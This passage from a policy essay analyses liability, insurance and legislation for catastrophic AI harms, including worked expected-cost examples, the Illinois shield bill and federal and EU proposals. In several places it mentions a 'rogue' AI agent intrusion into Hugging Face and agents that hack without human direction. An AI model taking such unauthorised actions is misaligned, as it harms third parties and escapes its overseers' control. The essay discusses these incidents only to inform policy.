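Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest form excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's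 *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

The number of filings doesn't measure how many policies have changed, because a filing only permits an insurer to make a change. Verisk's forms are optional, and many older kinds of policy still cover AI losses, as the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out. Bloomberg Law also describes the use of AI exclusions as limited so far. Policies written for AI can fill some gaps, but a few exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

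These exclusions mainly affect the businesses that deploy AI. A large deployer that loses its cover must pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them. A small one may be unable to pay without insurance, in which case the victims bear the loss instead of the insurer.

### Ceilings in customer contracts

Software companies commonly limit what a customer can recover from them, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent exposes patients' records. If the contract has this limit, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 of its own losses.

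The patients never agreed to that contract, so it does not limit what they can claim from the developer. Anthropic has told investors that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient" (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

The ceiling can still protect the developer indirectly. Patients may find it easier to prove a case against the hospital, which was responsible for their records. If the hospital has to pay them $5 million, it can pass on only $200,000 to the developer. A contract may also require the hospital to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders, although the developer can recover only what the hospital is able to pay. By contrast, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims.

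### Four proposals, tested on one example

Suppose a developer with $200 billion plans to deploy a system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. The system also has a 5% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, which would do $100 million in damage. Victims could prove the smaller accident half the time. A $300 million safety measure would halve both risks. For society as a whole, the measure is worth its price because it would prevent about $502 million in expected harm.

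The table compares ordinary liability with four proposals. It assumes that victims of the larger disaster could always prove their case, that insurers and the government charge fair prices that reflect the safety measure, and that other developers could contribute $2 trillion.

| Arrangement | Expected payments | Saving from the measure | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $22.5 million | $11 million | No |
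| Compulsory insurance for a further $20 billion | $24.5 million | $12 million | No |
| Shared liability (total for all developers) | $222.5 million | $111 million | No |
| Punitive damages after the smaller accident | $1,002.5 million | $501 million | Yes |
| Government insurance for the unpaid loss | $1,002.5 million | $501 million | Yes |

The first three arrangements fail because even $2.2 trillion is far less than $10 trillion. The other two make the developer pay for the larger disaster before it happens, but they require someone to estimate its probability.

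#### Compulsory insurance

Like the bonds that Texas required of oil drillers, $20 billion of insurance would matter most for firms with few assets. It would make little difference for a developer with $200 billion in assets, but would multiply the money available to victims by 21 for a developer with $1 billion.

Trout's case for a mandate for the largest developers therefore depends on the inspections and research that an insurer might pay for. A single developer may underinvest in safety research because rivals can copy the results, but an insurer covering all the major developers would benefit no matter which of them used the results.

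As with reactors, nobody knows how to price the risk. A fair premium for covering a $20 billion loss is $2 million if the yearly chance of that loss is 1 in 10,000, but $200 million if the chance is 1 in 100. Trout finds that insurers can usually price dangers they have identified but struggle with those nobody has thought of. An insurer can test a model before covering it, which helps with ordinary errors but may miss a rare failure.

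Insurance can also make the insured less careful. Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of this among drivers, and others that found that insurers of company directors did little to prevent misconduct. An insurer can save money by reducing either the chance of harm, p, or the chance of a successful lawsuit, q. According to work that Trout cites, some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. That lowers q and may raise p, because other companies cannot learn from the failure. Trout thinks strict liability would help, since it leaves less room to save money through legal tactics.

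#### Shared liability among developers

Under Friedman's proposal, other leading developers would have to pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Each would owe a share based on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling their systems.

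In the example, the responsible developer saves only $11 million by buying the measure. The other developers save another $100 million in total, which gives them a reason to press for it, but the combined savings are less than the $300 million. Shared liability would work better for a disaster whose damages the industry could pay. If the damage were $1 trillion and its probability 1 in 1,000, the measure would be worth $500 million to the industry, but only about $100 million of that would go to the responsible developer.

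Sharing the cost might also make a developer less careful if it expected rivals to pay. Friedman would therefore normally make the responsible developer spend all its assets before the others owe anything. This would leave its incentives roughly unchanged, but could destroy a company whose safety research the world needs, and a less careful firm might then buy its assets. Friedman's alternatives include starting the shared payments at a fixed sum or requiring the responsible developer to repay its rivals over time.

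Under the formula for dividing the bill, a developer that improved its safeguards would owe the same share as before unless it also reduced its computing power, models or sales. A rival's accident could also bankrupt a small developer, however careful the small developer had been. Kornhauser and Revesz describe this domino effect. Rivals may also refuse to open their laboratories to one another, or may need an exemption from competition law before they can cooperate.

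#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging a developer for an uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it. A court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, based on harm that could have happened but did not. In the simplest version of the formula, the punitive award is

P = U/m,

where U is the expected harm for which the developer would otherwise never pay, and m is the chance that a smaller accident leads to an award.

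In the example, the expected harm from the larger disaster is $1 billion. The developer's own $200 billion accounts for $20 million of that, so U is $980 million. The chance of a successful lawsuit over the smaller accident, m, is half of 5%, or 2.5%. The punitive award is therefore $980 million divided by 0.025, or $39.2 billion, on top of $100 million in compensation. Because the developer has a 2.5% chance of paying the punitive award, the award's expected cost equals U, and the developer buys the safety measure.

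Such an award would be almost 400 times the damage done. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that it would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to decide which small accidents are related to which catastrophes, and their estimates of the risk would vary widely. A court that underestimated the probability of the larger disaster by a factor of ten would award about $4 billion, while one that overestimated it by the same factor would award about $390 billion, more than the developer has. Trout suspects that developers facing such uncertainty would spend money on lawyers before safety.

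A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. Suppose another measure costs $300 million and halves the chance of the smaller accident but not of the disaster. It would save the developer about $491 million in expected awards but spare society only $2.5 million in expected harm. A court that knew this would double the award, because m had halved, and the measure would then cost the developer more than it saved. Weil would also base the award partly on whether precautions against the smaller accident would reduce the larger risk. Either correction requires a court to know a lot about how the system fails.

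The greatest difficulty is a disaster with no warning. As m falls, the necessary award grows, and below about 0.5% it exceeds the developer's $200 billion. If no smaller accident is likely, there is no case in which to award the damages. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that liability would then give developers too little reason to be careful. The method also depends on someone suing. Hugging Face did not, though the prospect of a multibillion-dollar award might have led it to do so.

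#### A government insurer with risk-based fees

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, developers training models above a certain size would have to buy government insurance against disasters that private insurers cannot afford to cover. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected damage, whether or not an accident occurred. The fee would work like a tax on risk, so it could apply even to human extinction, after which nobody could collect damages.

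The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each is. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and would earn more for giving an answer that proved more common than the group had predicted. For example, if respondents expected 15% of the group to choose a high estimate of the risk and 30% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly can then expect to earn the most by doing the same. To keep developers from understating their own risk, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

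Experts who are rewarded for honest estimates can still be wrong. In the 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Those figures cover AI in general, but estimates for a single training run could differ just as much. In the example, the fee would be about $10 million at odds of 1 in 1,000,000 and about $98 billion at odds of 1 in 100.

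The fee must also fall when a developer becomes safer. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear indemnity fees for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave the plant's owner no reason to improve anything else. But Trout would tie the AI fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. Unless the survey also compared developers' safeguards, a careful developer and a careless one could pay the same fee for models of the same size.

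The government would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research, giving more to projects that several developers supported. Under the standard matching formula, a project that received $100 million from one developer would get no match, while one that received $25 million from each of four developers would get another $300 million. Matching addresses a problem that Weil says liability alone cannot solve, which is that anyone can use the results of safety research without paying for them.

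All four proposals could push development abroad. Weil notes that a foreign developer would remain liable for harm it caused in the United States, but victims might be unable to collect damages if it had few assets there. Treaties could let courts in different countries enforce one another's judgments.

### Reputation, customers and owners

Developers have reasons other than lawsuits to avoid accidents. Customers can compare how often models make things up, so a more reliable model sells better. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers and that many of its large clients had no long-term contract. They could leave quickly after a serious failure. But customers care most about failures that affect them, and they have little basis for comparing developers on the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

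A catastrophe could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's. Trout points out that a careless developer would bear only part of that loss and its careful rivals would bear the rest. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of bad practice by both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

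The people who run AI companies have a lot to lose. Anthropic's seven founders own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, and they control most of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot easily force them to hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe. But if a disaster made those shares worthless, the founders would lose nothing more as shareholders from any further damage.

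AI developers would suffer in a global catastrophe too, but Tan's model of a race shows why that may not deter them. Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that they would arrive with or without him. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not take most of the necessary steps alone.

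It is hard for outsiders to judge how much developers spend on safety. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). That figure excludes staff time, and nobody has established what the right share would be.

Even selfless developers could make a disastrous mistake. Suppose ten of them each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release such a system. Trout argues that developers therefore need some way to check one another's decisions.

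### Whether governments would step in

All these pressures could weaken if companies expect the government to rescue them. Trout thinks a rescue is plausible if a disaster is large enough to require an emergency response and the government considers the industry vital to the economy or national security. Anthropic's huge commitments to its suppliers make the second condition more likely to be met, because its collapse would also hurt them.

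Instead of a bailout, the government might help by containing the damage, supporting victims, or giving the developer cheap loans and new contracts. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on federal emergency services, but Trout's brief review suggests they received little lasting subsidy. A disaster might turn the public against AI and lead to strict new rules, which would make generous help less likely.

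Some industry officials want the US government to promise in advance to cover liabilities that insurers will not. The effect on safety would depend on whether developers paid for the promise. If the government covered all damage above $20 billion for free, the developer in the example would expect to pay only $2 million for the larger disaster, down from $20 million under ordinary liability. If the government charged an accurate fee for the same protection, the developer would expect to pay the full $1 billion.

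## Laws and bills that would shield AI developers or make them pay

A government can also relieve developers of liability without promising to pay anyone. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed Senate Bill 3444, under which developers of the most advanced AI models would usually have owed nothing for certain disasters their models caused. The bill created no fund for victims, unlike the cap on nuclear liability, which comes with about $16 billion for them.

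### The Illinois shield

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, applies to "critical harms", which are events that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the harm must have come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from something the model did, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. An AI agent's hack of a power grid, carried out on its own, would qualify if the damage reached $1 billion, but a bridge collapse caused by a model's bad engineering advice probably would not.

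The protection covers anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million. A business that only deploys such a model gets no protection. To qualify, a developer must meet three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
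- It published a report at the time of release, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or let a US federal agency evaluate its models.

OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also wanted states to adopt matching rules that could become a national standard, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

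Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, since a developer would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller accidents, but recklessness is hard to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities, such as using explosives, usually doesn't depend on the injurer's state of mind.

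In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had only been "silent" on it. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The Senate never voted on the bill and sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### What the shield would do to expected liability

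The shield would leave a developer's liability unchanged below the threshold and reduce it sharply above. Suppose victims can prove ordinary negligence half the time but recklessness only 5% of the time, and the developer has $200 billion. If an accident of the kind the bill covers happens, the developer can expect to pay these amounts:

| Property damage | Ordinary negligence law | With the shield |
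|---|---|---|
| $800 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

A developer would therefore expect to pay less for a $2 billion disaster than for an $800 million accident. An automatic shutdown that limited the damage from $2 billion to $800 million would save the developer $600 million per accident under ordinary law, but would cost it an extra $300 million with the shield. A developer that left the shutdown out for this reason might well be reckless, but victims would have to prove recklessness.

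The shield would also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. If a $20 billion accident had a 1% chance of happening, a $40 million safety measure that halved that chance would spare other people $100 million in expected harm. Under ordinary law, the measure would save the developer $50 million, so the developer would buy it. With the shield, it would save the developer only $5 million, which is less than the measure costs.

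The shield would most weaken the developer's incentive to prevent losses between $1 billion and its total assets, the range in which liability could otherwise work. It would matter less for the very largest disasters, because the developer in the example could pay only 2% of a $10 trillion loss anyway and so already had far too little reason to prevent one. Some of the cost would also move to deployers, since victims could still sue a hospital or bank that used the model. That business would often have less money than the developer and less control over how the model behaved.

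### Whether published safety plans could replace the lost incentive

A conditional liability shield gives developers a reason to meet its conditions. In the $20 billion example, the shield would cut the developer's expected liability from $100 million to $10 million, so the developer would spend up to $90 million to qualify. If the law made the $40 million measure a condition, the developer would pay for it. The shield could then lead the developer to take as much care as it would under a well-designed negligence rule.

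Under the Illinois bill, however, each developer would write its own conditions for the shield. Its protocol would have to describe how it tests its models, what results would count as a critical risk, and how it would respond, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of these. A developer that broke its own protocol would lose the shield, so it would be legally safest to promise little. Developers could also redact trade secrets and anything that might weaken security if disclosed, which would make the protocols harder for outsiders to judge.

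The conditions also applied only up to a model's release, so a developer could keep the shield even if it stopped following its protocol afterward, when customers would be giving the model new tasks and more access. It is unclear how the conditions would apply to a model that a company never releases, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Publishing plans still has some value, because researchers and journalists can compare them and victims can cite a broken promise as evidence of recklessness. But a plan can replace liability only if someone other than the developer sets a minimum standard and checks that the developer meets it.

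### The law Illinois passed

Anthropic supported a different measure, Senate Bill 3261, which would have required outside audits of developers' safety plans and reports of serious incidents. The version Munis described in April would also have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill later became Senate Bill 315, which focused on catastrophic risks and which both companies supported.

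The Illinois Senate passed the state's AI accountability bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. California and New York already had similar laws on transparency and reporting, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

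The law takes effect in 2028 and applies to developers of the most capable models with at least $500 million in revenue. They must publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to confirm that they follow it, though these audits would reveal little about whether the framework is strong enough. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

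Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, or 0.3% of the smallest property loss the rejected shield would have covered. The law explicitly gives private citizens no new right to sue. But it does not give developers the shield either, and audit and incident reports could help victims prove negligence under ordinary law.

### Bills that would make developers pay

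After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress proposed making AI companies easier to sue or prosecute. These federal and state measures differ in whom they would hold liable and what a victim or prosecutor would have to prove:

| Measure | Who would be liable | What someone must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Missing safeguards or reckless use | Announced October 1, 2026 |
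| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by the developer's agent, with easier access to court for third parties | Draft released October 7, 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers, and some deployers | Negligence, a defective product or a broken warranty | Discussion draft released March 18, 2026 |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | Developers | Harm by the AI system, but no carelessness by its developer | Still proposals in April 2026 |

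Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote the first of these bills with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The federal hacking law requires intent, and the bill would close the gap this leaves. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either one. As of November, the law firm Dickinson Wright still found no federal statute on liability for AI agents (*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026).

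OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. A court would only have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and its unused monitors would be strong evidence that they were not. Without the phrase "had reason to know", a developer could reduce its liability by not testing for dangerous abilities.

Hawley sums up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That slogan describes strict liability, but his bill is closer to negligence because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone injured by an AI system that gave a wrong medical dose.

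Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties most need such a law because they have no contract with the developer.

The broadest federal proposal is the nearly 300-page draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft covers harms including physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish. Victims usually have to show that a safer design was possible, but the draft would waive this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused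 a system would be liable as if it had developed the system.

If both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm, the draft would make them jointly and severally liable. Suppose an AI agent causes $5 million of harm to a clinic's patients, a court finds the clinic and the developer equally responsible, and the clinic can pay only $1 million. Under several liability, the developer would owe $2.5 million and the patients would recover $3.5 million. Under joint and several liability, the patients could collect the remaining $4 million from the developer. The developer would then have reason to care whether its customers were careful and insured, though it might also refuse to sell to small clinics, as DuPont refused to supply implant makers.

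The draft would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright describes one major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by late March. In June she was negotiating with the White House over a package that would limit state AI laws in exchange for protections for children and against deepfakes, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would also apply product liability to AI. It would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

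The state bills go furthest toward holding developers liable without proof of fault. Munis reports that Weil worked with lawmakers in Rhode Island and New York on making developers pay more. The Rhode Island bill, first introduced in 2025, would make a developer strictly liable when its model injured someone who was not using it. This would apply if the same conduct by a human would have been a tort or a crime and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the injury. The bill is close to Weil's idea of treating an AI agent like an employee.

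### The September hearing and proposals for a duty of care

Hawley promoted his bill on September 30 at a hearing of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He predicted that developers who expected to be liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. He also opposed exempting AI companies from antitrust law, which Friedman's shared liability might require.

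Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support cases against AI companies. But he warned that the need to prove intent limits the use of criminal law, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

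Chris Painter, who heads the AI evaluation group METR, said that agents now work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter called for more public information about incidents and safeguards, not for a particular liability rule. His description still supports Ohm's proposal, because if reasonable care cannot include close human supervision, victims will bear more of the remaining harm under a negligence rule.

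Other proposals would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Blackburn's draft would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm and would create a separate duty for chatbots. Anthropic proposed a federal duty of care in October 2026. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a broader framework for catastrophic AI risks on October 7, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

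A duty of care would prevent a court in a negligence case from holding that a developer owed strangers no duty, but victims would still have to prove that the developer fell short and that this caused their loss. The duty would raise q most if the law also specified what reasonable care includes, such as monitoring agents during dangerous tests. Like any negligence rule, though, it would do more to improve care than to restrain activity.

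### Europe keeps one of two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence. If a victim showed that the provider had broken a duty of care, it would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims who allege negligence still depend on each country's rules of proof.

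A second reform, the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, did become law. EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it will apply to products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the maker strictly liable for defects, which can include a harmful update or a missing security update. Noncommercial open-source software is exempt.

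When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. If a defect in an AI model makes a medical tool unsafe, an injured patient can claim the full loss from either the toolmaker or the model's developer. Neither can use a contract to escape its liability to the patient. A supplier whose component worked properly is not liable, which is roughly the rule that protected DuPont.

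Even under strict liability, a victim must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive lightens this burden in several ways:

- Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, they presume that the product was defective.
- They also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
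- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

These rules raise q without raising damages. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of proving what went wrong inside an AI model, but a 60% chance of showing that a defect probably caused the injury. If the second showing creates a presumption that the company cannot rebut, the company's expected liability doubles.

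The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim mainly for injury, psychological harm and damage to personal property or data. The directive also lets a company avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defense in some cases. The defense could matter most for new kinds of AI failure, including those a developer might have discovered by doing more research.

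### Whether liability should lead or follow regulation

These laws combine liability with safety rules in different proportions, and legal scholars disagree about which to rely on more. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that liability should play an important but supporting role beside regulation. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and damages for the worst harms may exceed what any company can pay. Judges and juries also have little expertise in advanced AI, so developers cannot easily predict what a court will require. A regulator can employ specialists and require precautions before anyone gets hurt.

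Weil replied that liability should be the centerpiece, because developers know more about their systems than regulators do and would pay more if those systems were more dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is safe should expect strict liability to cost developers very little, and anyone who thinks it is dangerous should want them to pay a lot. Both could therefore support the same law, though they would probably disagree about how strict a licensing system should be.

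In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability does better when private parties know more than regulators about the risk, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after an accident. Regulation does better when private parties cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit.

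The developer can pay for an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion and knows the most about its own agents, so liability could give developers much of the incentive they need to be careful, if victims could prove their case and were willing to sue. Nobody could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and Weil's punitive damages would require a court to estimate the risk of one. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, but it could require a particular precaution, such as monitoring every dangerous test, without estimating the whole risk.

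Neither side would rely on liability or regulation alone, so their positions are closer than the word "centerpiece" suggests. They disagree mainly about whether it is harder for a court to put a price on the risk or for a regulator to know which precautions to require. Weil's case is stronger if many safety measures have no agreed design yet. If some measures are already well understood and companies are failing to use them, as OpenAI failed to use its monitors, requiring them directly would be quicker than waiting for a lawsuit.

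### Innovation, China and the White House

The White House has chosen liability over regulation, though for different reasons from Weil's. President Trump has repeatedly argued that new rules would slow American AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the administration wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this approach to cause disputes over who pays. Weil would also rely on lawsuits, but only after changing the law so that victims could win them. If victims rarely win, relying on lawsuits leaves most of the existing gap between what developers pay and the harm they might cause.

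On September 29, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety controls and audits. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, replied the next day that a company could stop being morally bound. Victims cannot enforce the pledge, though a company that publicly promised certain controls and then neglected them might face a claim for deceptive practices.

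Most Republicans at Hawley's hearing stressed competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa warned against falling behind. The full argument is that if American developers slow down to avoid lawsuits, Chinese developers will build the same systems anyway, so the risk would remain and China would gain the economic and military benefits.

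Industry groups also argue that liability would hold back innovation at home. NetChoice (2026), whose members include large technology companies, told Illinois lawmakers that a bill on AI chatbots and children would create an "untenable" liability regime and deprive residents of useful products. Liability can have that effect, as it did when suppliers left the medical implant market, but the high cost of defending against weak claims is also a reason to define developers' duties and let courts dismiss such claims early.

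The cost of liability also depends on how dangerous the systems are. A new law that added $500 million a year to Anthropic's expected liability would probably not decide a race with China, since that sum is about 1.5% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Liability large enough to decide the race would mean either that courts were overestimating the harm or that the systems were very dangerous. The same $500 million could ruin a small developer, so strict liability might leave the market to a few large companies.

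Liability would not handicap American companies in every market, because a Chinese developer would face the same law for harm it did in the United States, and usually only local rules would apply in other countries. The argument about competition with China is therefore stronger against laws that make American developers do less research than against laws that make them do it more carefully. Developers can keep testing their agents while monitoring them, as OpenAI did after the intrusion.
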